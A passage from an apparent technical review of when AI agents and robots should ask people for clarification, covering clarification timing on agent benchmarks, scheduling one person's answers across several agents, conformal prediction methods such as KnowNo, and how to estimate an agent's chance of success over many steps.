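| Input, TheAgentCompany | 50 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through as at the start, and useless by 70%. This is the clearest result, but it comes from only 18 cases, of which 14 succeeded with the early message and 7 with the late one. The same pattern didn't appear on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% still did much better than agents that never learned it. On TheAgentCompany, success was so rare even with full instructions that timing could hardly make a difference.

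Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as where the data are, keeps its value until about halfway. On MCP-Atlas, that conclusion depends on the difference between 0.36 and 0.33, or about one case out of 28. A slower decline is plausible because agents can often find an input by exploring, such as by listing a database's tables. But the statistical tests did not identify a point up to which input information clearly helped. They also claim in the abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, which the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict.

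Late answers wasted more work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of the extra actions taught the agent something useful.

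The researchers also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which models could ask questions at any time, after a warning that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider this much too late for questions about the goal. They may be right, but the evidence for an early deadline comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, and on TheAgentCompany the timing of goal information made no measurable difference. GPT-5.2 also completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, despite asking more often, though the two models differ in many other ways.

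The office assistant should find out which meeting the user means before it sends any notices. Details that affect only a later step, such as the wording of an apology to Sam, can wait a little.

### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents at once can answer only one of them at a time, so each question also delays answers to the other agents. Wang and colleagues study this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent in their model lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search for that information, do other work or wait, with or without a question pending. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question per period.

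The model splits the penalty for asking into one part for notifying the person, one for the time they spend answering, and one for every period in which a task remains unfinished. The split matters because an agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds first, which avoids the answering penalty but not the notification penalty. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do asks immediately if the notification penalty is at most 1.5, only after three failed searches if it is 8, and only after six if it is 60.

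Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask sooner. Suppose that the notification, the answer and each period of delay all carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of settling the matter, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work should search first, for an expected total penalty of 3.1, compared with 3.3 if it asks first. But if it also has one period of work left, asking first has a slightly lower expected penalty, 3.55 compared with 3.6, because the agent can work while the person answers but not while it searches. Asking first means the person has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

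With several agents, it would be convenient to give each question a priority based on its own task and have the person answer the highest one. Wang and colleagues show that no such ranking is always optimal. In their example, a search always reveals whether the records hold the answer, and the person is always available:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
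|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. A ranking that scores A and B separately would put them in the same order in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

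The exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The price of sharing the person between tasks i and j is

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

where V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i if it has the person to itself, and V_ij is the lowest expected cost of both tasks if they share the person. The policy estimates the cost of a whole set of tasks by adding up the individual costs and all the pairwise prices. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. For example, suppose two tasks can do nothing but wait for a person who is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other. The cheaper task goes second and waits two extra periods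 on average, so the price is 2.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. Most of that saving comes from weighing searches against questions properly. The pairwise prices contribute less, since a version of the policy that ignored the competition between agents cost only 1.1% more on average. The prices matter more as the number of agents grows, and with 48 tasks they reduced the cost by 12%.

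The policy also requires estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. With wrong estimates, its average gap from the optimum stayed below 1%, but the worst case was 10%. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy did worse than the version that ignored competition.

Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents choose suppliers in sets of four purchases, with a scripted person answering their questions. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11% less than the policy that ignored competition. The standard deviation across the ten sets was 27%, so the average is uncertain, although their model had predicted a similar saving of 9%. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

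The agents made no errors in this test, which fits the theory's strong assumptions that every answer and every successful search is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. A real person handling a dozen questions at once may answer some carelessly, which lowers the value of asking. The model also leaves out acting on the likelier reading, which was the office assistant's best option when undoing a mistake reduced the payoff by 1. In that case, acting is worth 9.7, while asking a question that also reduces the payoff by 1 is worth 9.

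## Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction works even if the agent's probabilities are wrong, unlike confidence thresholds and the value-of-information rule, which assume they are accurate. It uses a record of past cases to turn the probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The agent acts if the set has one option and asks if it has several.

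### From probabilities to a set of options

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration cases that were not used to train the model, each labelled with the right option. Suppose a developer has 19 past requests to a household robot and wants the set to contain the right option for 90% of new requests.

1. For each past request, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the right option and subtracts it from 1. The result is called the nonconformity score. It is high when the model gave the right option a low probability.
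2. The developer sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. With n cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so it is the 18th smallest score.
3. For each new request, the robot scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.05, the robot keeps two and asks for help. When the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, it keeps one and acts.

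The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the past requests and the new one would not change their joint distribution. The right option for the new request has a score that is still unknown, but it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 past scores. In 18 of those places it is at or below the cut-off, so the right option stays in the set with a probability of at least 18/20. This probability is called coverage, though in selective prediction coverage means the share of cases acted on.

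The argument doesn't depend on how the model produced its probabilities. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which uses the method to put error ranges around grades given by language models, lists this as an advantage, along with not having to modify the model. But the method needs enough cases. With eight cases and a 10% error rate, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set is the one with every option.

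Unlike a confidence threshold, the resulting rule also depends on the probability of the second-best option. With a cut-off of 0.20, the robot acts when the probabilities are 0.62, 0.19, 0.10 and 0.09 but asks when they are 0.75, 0.22, 0.02 and 0.01, even though it is more confident in its best option in the second case. The rule also does not account for the stakes of a request, so a developer who fears mistakes can only set a lower error rate for all requests.

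### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, a user tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, gives the language model a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and has it write four different next steps, labelled A to D. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then asks the model which option is right and reads the probability of each letter, which avoids the bias against long answers that comes from comparing the probabilities of full sentences.

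Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options. If only the plastic bowl remains, the robot puts it in the microwave. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to pick an option from the set. If the right option is "not listed", the person picks it and says what to do instead. If the right option is missing from the set, the person stops the robot. The robot normally carries on with the task after the answer, so this is a clarifying question rather than an escalation.

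The exchangeability argument fails if a developer treats each step of a task as a separate case, because each scene depends on what the robot did before. Lin and colleagues note that agents generally break the assumption of independent data for this reason. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. For each calibration task, they take the lowest probability that the model gave to a right option at any step and subtract it from 1 to get the task's score. If the right options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. They compute the cut-off from these scores and apply it at every step of a new task.

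If the right option passes at the new task's worst step, it passes at every other step too. The robot then either acts correctly or receives a correct answer at each step, so it stays on the kind of path that the calibration tasks followed. But a longer task is more likely to include a step where the right option looks unlikely. Calibrating on long tasks therefore tends to let more options into every set, which makes the robot ask more often.

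### Tests on a simulated arm and real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, using Google's PaLM-2L as the planner. Each instruction was ambiguous in one of three ways: it called a bowl a "receptacle", asked for "a few blocks", or said to put a block "next to" a bowl when the user cared which side. The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials per type of ambiguity.

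Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler methods. Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes the target, which would work if the probabilities were calibrated. Ensemble Set does the same with the frequency of each answer over 20 different prompts. Of the other three, one prompts the model to write the set itself, one prompts it to say whether it is certain, and one never has the robot ask for help.

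KnowNo stayed closest to the target success rate overall. On the most ambiguous instructions, it needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set at the same success rate. Ensemble Set also did well at some success rates, but it needed 20 times the computation. In some scenarios, none of its 20 prompts produced the right answer, so it gave the right option a probability of zero.

The researchers then tested two real robots. The first sorted three toy foods by a simulated person's tastes, which the prompt only partly revealed. This test had a target of 75% and 50 trials per method. The second robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so the two methods' help rates are comparable.

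| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set on both robots, but the food-sorting robot still asked at least one question in 92% of its trials. The researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary requests might need fewer questions.

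The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but completed only 76% of its tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses.

### What coverage does and does not promise

For a single decision, the set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over new cases and possible draws of the calibration cases. This guarantee requires exchangeability and a right option on the list. KnowNo's fifth option ensures that the list includes a right option, but leaves the person to supply any step the model failed to think of. On exchangeability, *INSIGHT* (2025), which predicts when a robot needs help and uses conformal thresholds for comparison, notes that the guarantee formally holds only when the tuning, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

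The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer normally has only one, and its coverage may fall below the target. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, about one set in five gives a cut-off whose true coverage is below 85%. Ren and colleagues use a stricter formula that gives a single calibration set a 99% chance of meeting the target. With their 400 cases, a developer who wants 85% coverage has to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling the 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

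Coverage is also an average over different kinds of request. Suppose 80% of an office assistant's requests concern the calendar and 20% concern payments. If its prediction sets contain the right option for 98% of the calendar requests but only 58% of the payment requests, overall coverage is exactly 90%. That meets the promised rate, but the user would still have good reason not to trust the assistant with payments.

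Coverage also doesn't limit the error rate of the decisions a robot makes alone, which is a more useful number for someone deciding how much to leave to the robot. KnowNo's kitchen robot had a wrong plan in 13% of cases and acted without asking in 33%. If all the wrong plans came from cases where it didn't ask, it was wrong in 39% of the decisions it made alone. The real figure is probably lower, since some of the sets with several options may also have lacked the right one, but the coverage guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

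*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies a two-step method to language models that pick the best of several responses. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the best response at a chosen rate. A statistical test then checks whether the model can reliably pick one response from the list. If it can't, the system abstains or escalates.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks, either. Suppose a model's probabilities for five options are unrelated to which one is right. To contain the right option 90% of the time, its sets must keep 4.5 of the five options on average, so the robot asks almost every time. A milder version of this occurred when Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E over A and B regardless of what they stood for. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the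 share of cases with a question rose from 67% to 86%.

The success guarantee also depends on people answering correctly. At the kitchen robot's help rate, a person who picks the wrong option once in twenty questions could lower the success rate by about three percentage points.

### Guarantees for each kind of case

One remedy for uneven coverage is to compute a separate cut-off for each kind of case. The office assistant's developer could calibrate calendar requests and payments separately, giving each its own 90% guarantee. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses this approach for a system that rewords instructions to a robot when it predicts the new wording will work better. The researchers calibrate the decision to limit how often the system rewords an instruction when the original would have worked better. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls by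 language models, controlling risk for each role and not only in total.

Each group needs at least nine labelled cases for a 10% error rate, and far more for a reliable cut-off, so a developer who keeps dividing the cases into smaller groups soon runs out of data. A guarantee for each individual request would need many labelled copies of that request. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses calibrated abstention and escalation for groups of language models, therefore warns that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. It recommends both testing in the specific field of use and qualified human oversight before anyone relies on the method where errors are serious.

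### Better probabilities, fewer questions

Since the cut-off already ensures coverage, improving the model's probabilities mainly reduces the number of questions. Introspective planning, which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, improves them by retrieving examples of reasoning about similar requests before the model scores its options. It keeps KnowNo's assumptions and also requires somebody to build the library of examples.

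Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, instead have the model list what the user might mean, give each meaning a probability, and then judge the options under each meaning. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all the actions the robot has considered use the right-hand hole. A model asked directly favours that hole because it is the only one offered, but a model that first lists both possible meanings has to give some probability to "none of the above", in case the user is left-handed.

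In their tests, this gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions. Having the model reason step by step before giving probabilities did much worse. It often treated clear cases as ambiguous and asked nearly every time, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make the sets smaller.

They also changed what the set should contain. If a user asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite, KnowNo's guarantee requires only one of them to be in the set. Yuan and colleagues require the set to include every suitable option, so that the robot asks instead of guessing at a preference. This will annoy a user who doesn't mind which soda they get.

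### When the robot cannot carry out the plan

Yuan and colleagues' main change is to drop the assumption that a robot can carry out any plan. Their robot samples ten possible movement sequences from a learned policy. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show, to predict the result of each sequence, and a language model describes the results in words. A second language model gives a probability to each distinct description and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction builds the set from these probabilities.

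If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a clarifying question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control, and the researchers use the corrections to train an addition to the policy.

They calibrated the method on 80 scene-instruction pairs, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. The table shows the share of successful trials when the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins.

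| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated choice among movements | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice with clarifying questions | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated choice after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is one trial. The improvement on ambiguous instructions is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between the middle two rows on clear instructions is not. Success was somewhat lower in simulation and on a task that required inserting a block into a hole, because the world model predicted precise contact badly.

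As that weakness shows, the guarantee depends on the world model predicting results accurately and on the descriptions being correct and complete, although it no longer requires that the robot be able to carry out every plan. The researchers also have to recalibrate after training because training changes the movements the policy produces. Half of the calibration instructions were ambiguous, so the 85% applies to that mixture, which may not match the requests in a real kitchen.

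*CPNav* (2026) also applies conformal prediction to actions rather than plans. It builds sets from a vision-language model's scores for the directions a robot could take while searching for an object. Earlier methods for this task estimated when to stop exploring but gave no statistical guarantee for the moves.

### Calibrating on whether the task succeeded

Another way to avoid assuming perfect execution is to calibrate on complete tasks and count the failures. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this for robots whose policy turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots don't choose from a list of options, so they train a small network to predict how far the robot's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, the expert chooses the action.

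To set the threshold, the developer runs the robot on every calibration task at each candidate threshold. The developer keeps the thresholds with few enough failures to show statistically that the true failure rate is below the limit, then chooses the one at which the robot asks the expert least often. For example, suppose the limit is 20%, there are 200 calibration tasks, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold. If the developer tests only one threshold, it passes if the robot fails at most 30 tasks. If the developer tests ten, each passes only if the robot fails at most 25, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck.

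The researchers tested three policies on four sets of simulated tasks and met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. The table gives the results for the π0-FAST policy.

| Task set | Target | Success without help | Success with help | Actions chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Object | 80% | 72.0% | 78.9% | 43.2% |
| Goal | 80% | 70.4% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
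| Long | 40% | 34.2% | 42.7% | 66.3% |

The one miss is small enough to be chance. The learned signal clearly helps, since it raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%, while calling the expert equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%. But meeting a target may not mean much. In the last row, the expert chose two thirds of the actions, and the robot still failed more than half of the long tasks. The expert was a separately trained policy, and the bound on failure that Liu and colleagues prove includes the expert's own failure rate.

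This approach makes the fewest assumptions about planning and execution, but it takes the most work to calibrate because every calibration task must be run separately for each candidate threshold. That is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot, where failures can also break things. The robot stores the expert's corrections and uses them as examples later. In the tests, this raised success and reduced the need for help, but every update to the stored examples changed the robot's behaviour, so it had to be recalibrated each time.

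### Several robots

Treating a team of robots as one large robot quickly becomes impractical. If three robots each have ten possible actions, there are 1,000 joint actions to score at every moment. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account, which requires only 30 scores. Each robot also gets its own set of options, so the user can see which robot needs help. The robots choose from a fixed list of skills and objects rather than from steps written by a language model.

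The guarantee still applies to the whole mission. As in KnowNo, the researchers calibrate on the lowest probability in each sequence, but the sequence now includes every robot's choice at every moment. A mission with three robots and five moments has 15 choices, and any of them can lower the minimum. The guarantee still depends on KnowNo's assumptions that robots carry out actions without error and that people answer correctly. The basic version also assumes that the locations of all objects are known and don't change. Wang and colleagues report that their method needed less computation and less human help than the centralised versions, and that the advantage was larger for larger teams.

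When a robot has several options in its set, the team first chooses again in a different order, and a person decides only after a set number of attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the calibration tasks can also include different orders. Including them is not quite enough, because the team stops as soon as every robot has a single option. It therefore selects an order that makes the robots look certain, even though they might be wrong. Asking a person immediately would avoid this problem but would mean more questions.

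## Uncertainty over a long sequence of actions

KnowNo handles tasks with several steps by treating each whole task as one calibration case. Most agents instead produce a confidence figure at every step. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that the whole task will succeed only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For example, two independent steps that are each 90% likely to go right have an 81% chance of both going right. An agent's steps are rarely independent, because each step builds on the one before.

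Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show how wrong the product of an agent's step-by-step confidences can be. Suppose both steps of a task succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, because each step succeeds half the time. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

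For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With success rates of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The office assistant's steps would probably have a positive correlation. If it has picked the wrong meeting with Sam, it will also look up the wrong attendees and send them the wrong notice. For tasks with more than two steps, even the correlations between every pair of steps don't determine the chance that all of them succeed.

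Step-level calibration differs from trajectory-level calibration. An agent is calibrated at the step level if, for example, the steps it is 90% confident in succeed 90% of the time. It is calibrated at the trajectory level if, for example, the runs it gives a 70% chance of eventual success do succeed 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues require trajectory-level calibration separately at each step number, among the runs that get that far, so that overconfidence late in a run can't cancel out underconfidence early on. A person deciding whether to let an agent carry on needs the trajectory-level figure.

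The difference between the two depends partly on what counts as a successful step. In the coin example, a step succeeds if it achieves its own local goal. A developer could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still be completed after it, so that the whole task succeeds exactly when every step does. But labeling steps this way requires knowing whether the task can still succeed, which is the question the agent was trying to answer.

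### The hazard

Multiplication does work with a different set of probabilities. The hazard λ_t is the chance that step t fails, given that no earlier step has failed. If one failed step ruins the task, the chance of success over T steps is

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

This is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other, because each hazard takes the earlier steps into account. When both steps of the coin example succeed on heads, the hazards are 0.5 and 0, which gives the correct 50%. When they succeed on opposite sides, the hazards are 0.5 and 1, which gives 0%.

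Small hazards add up over a long task. If the hazard is 1% at every step, about 37% of tasks with 100 steps succeed.

| Hazard at each step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Small errors in confidence also compound. An agent that reports 97% confidence at each step when its true success rate is 95% is only slightly overconfident. Over 50 independent steps, multiplying its reported figures gives a 22% chance that every step succeeds, but the true chance is 8%.

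Dependence between steps usually makes the product of their success rates too low, because when failures cluster in the same runs, more runs avoid failure altogether. Lin and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of the runs that got that far had made no mistake. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Failures cluster partly because some games are harder than others. When the researchers compared repeated runs of the same game, the correlation between a step's success and a clean record up to that point was only 0.035, though it rose to 0.395 when they required each step to make progress.

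Either of these errors can matter more, depending on the task. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, overconfidence in the individual answers shifted the product by 0.47, while dependence between the answers shifted it by only 0.05.

The hazard late in a task is hard to measure because few runs get that far without a failure. If the hazard is 5% per step, only about six of 1,000 recorded runs would reach step 100 without one.

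### When an agent can recover from a mistake

The hazard formula assumes that a failed step can't be repaired, but agents retry failed tool calls, rewrite queries and change their plans. When they can do this, the formula gives the chance of a run without mistakes, which may be much lower than the chance of success.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026) avoid the assumption by modelling the agent as a Markov chain, which moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure. Suppose that at each step an agent on the right track has a 10% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of going off track. Once off track, it has a 50% chance of getting back at each step and a 10% chance of failing for good. The chances of eventual success r satisfy

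r_on = 0.10 + 0.85 r_on + 0.05 r_off and r_off = 0.50 r_on + 0.40 r_off,

so an agent on the right track has a 92% chance of success, and one that has gone off track still has 77%. If every slip were final, the first figure would be 67%. The model is only as good as its states, though, and this version sets no limit on the number of steps.

A step limit can make a large difference. In their ALFWorld tests, Lin and colleagues used a planner supplied with the simulation to compute how many actions remained before the goal, and counted a step as a mistake if it increased that number. Qwen3.5-9B made at least one mistake in 201 of 512 runs. In 60% of those runs, it later got back to where it had been before its first mistake, but it completed the task in only 10%. The researchers attribute the low completion rate to the 50-step limit, because the agent had used many of its steps to recover from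 mistakes. That is probably only part of the explanation, since harder tasks would cause both more mistakes and more failures.

By their figures, about 22% of the runs without any mistake still failed, because an agent can use up its 50 steps on actions that neither help nor harm. A failed step doesn't guarantee that the run will fail either, so a score based only on the success of individual steps will misjudge many runs.

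### Combining uncertainty from every step

Several methods try to do better than the product. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, propose a weighted average of the uncertainty at each step. They compute a step's uncertainty U_i from the average log-probability of its tokens, then give the step a weight W_i that is larger when the agent seems to have lost its way. The score for a run of N steps is

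U = √( (1/N) Σ (W_i U_i)² ).

Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If each step has a weight of 1, the score is 0.38. Doubling the weight of the last step raises the score to 0.71. The score can rank runs by risk, but it is not the probability that a run will fail.

The weights come from two distances that a small language model estimates, one between the original question and the agent's work so far, and the other between the agent's latest action and what it got back. A hidden Markov model, trained on runs that people labelled step by step, uses these distances to infer whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course.

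The researchers tested this on agents that looked up answers online. The table gives each score's AUROC, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, MMLU questions are exam questions, and StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Model and test | Best score from the final step alone | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
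|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Including the earlier steps helped a little, and the weights made a large difference only on StrategyQA. Zhao and colleagues credit the hidden Markov model, but using the raw distances as weights worked about as well, and it doesn't require labelled runs. With Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, the raw distances did slightly better, at 0.81. The tasks are short and the models are old, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that takes fifty actions.

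UProp, which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to isolate the uncertainty that comes from what the model doesn't know. Lin and colleagues describe it as an application of the chain rule for mutual information:

I(θ; a₁, …, a_T) = Σ_t I(θ; a_t | everything before step t),

where θ stands for whatever the model is unsure about and a_t is the action at step t. To estimate each term, UProp samples other ways the run could have gone and measures how much the probabilities of the next action change. If the office assistant would open the calendar next in every sampled run, that step adds nothing. If its next action varies widely from one sampled run to another, the step adds a lot. The sampling makes this expensive for long tasks.

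Holistic Trajectory Calibration (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts success from features of the whole run, ranging from its overall course to the stability of small details. It fits a simple model to these features instead of starting from a formula for combining steps. The model produces a calibrated probability and shows which features lowered it. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, including kinds of task that the model had not been fitted to. Because the method learns from the final outcomes of past runs, it can allow for recovery and for dependence between steps, but it needs a record of those outcomes.

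Many of these methods are special cases of the total uncertainty U that Oh and colleagues add up from the request and every later action and observation:

U(run) = U(task, request) + Σ_t [ U(action t | run so far) + U(observation t | action t, environment) ].

With one step and no observation, the formula reduces to the uncertainty about the question plus the uncertainty about the answer, and most work on language models measures only the latter. Methods for multi-step reasoning drop the observations and add up the remaining terms, keep the largest, or take a weighted average, as Zhao and colleagues do.

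A total of this kind can be high even when the agent is unlikely to fail. An assistant that is equally likely to check the calendar or the mail first is uncertain about its next action, but both choices may be fine. No term is negative, so the total never falls as the agent takes more steps. Asking the user which meeting they mean adds a term for the question and another for the reply, and the benefit appears only as smaller terms later. Oh and colleagues accept that averages over steps may not suit tasks in which an agent can reduce its own uncertainty.

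They tried three simple scores on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They averaged each score over the agent's actions, leaving out the terms for observations, and measured how well the average predicted whether the agent would complete the task.

| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, log-probability | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
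| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these figures are close to chance, and the last row is based on very few failures. The test does not show whether the full formula would do better, because nobody has a good estimate of the uncertainty in how a customer will reply or what a database will return.

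### Stated confidence compared with a step counter

A score can predict failure just because it reflects how long a run has lasted. Failing agents tend to keep going until they run out of steps, so any number that changes steadily during a run will seem to predict failure. Lin and colleagues therefore compared agents' forecasts with a baseline fitted to past outcomes using only the current step number.

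In the experiments, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each, and Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played ALFWorld games of up to 50 steps. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and an estimated probability that the whole task would succeed. The table compares that probability with the actual success rate of the runs still going at that step. A positive gap means overconfidence.

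| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning was most needed. Llama's gap of 0.83 means its average forecast of success was at least 83%, even though at most 17% of the runs succeeded. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts, but the other three models show the same pattern.

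A single calibration score for the whole run can hide this. Suppose that 80% of runs with an early forecast of 70% succeed, but only 40% of those with a late forecast of 70% do. If there are three early forecasts for every late one, the overall success rate is exactly 70%, and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts were 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth, while its calibration error over all steps was 0.125. A correction fitted to all the forecasts together reduced that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Developers who recalibrate an agent should therefore check the result at each stage of a run.

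The forecasts did not consistently beat the step number at distinguishing successful runs from failing ones. On ALFWorld, the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, while the models' forecasts had 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's figure is below chance, meaning its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs last about three steps, the step number was nearly useless. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but were much further from the actual success rates. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts ranked runs slightly better, at 0.59 compared with 0.56, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

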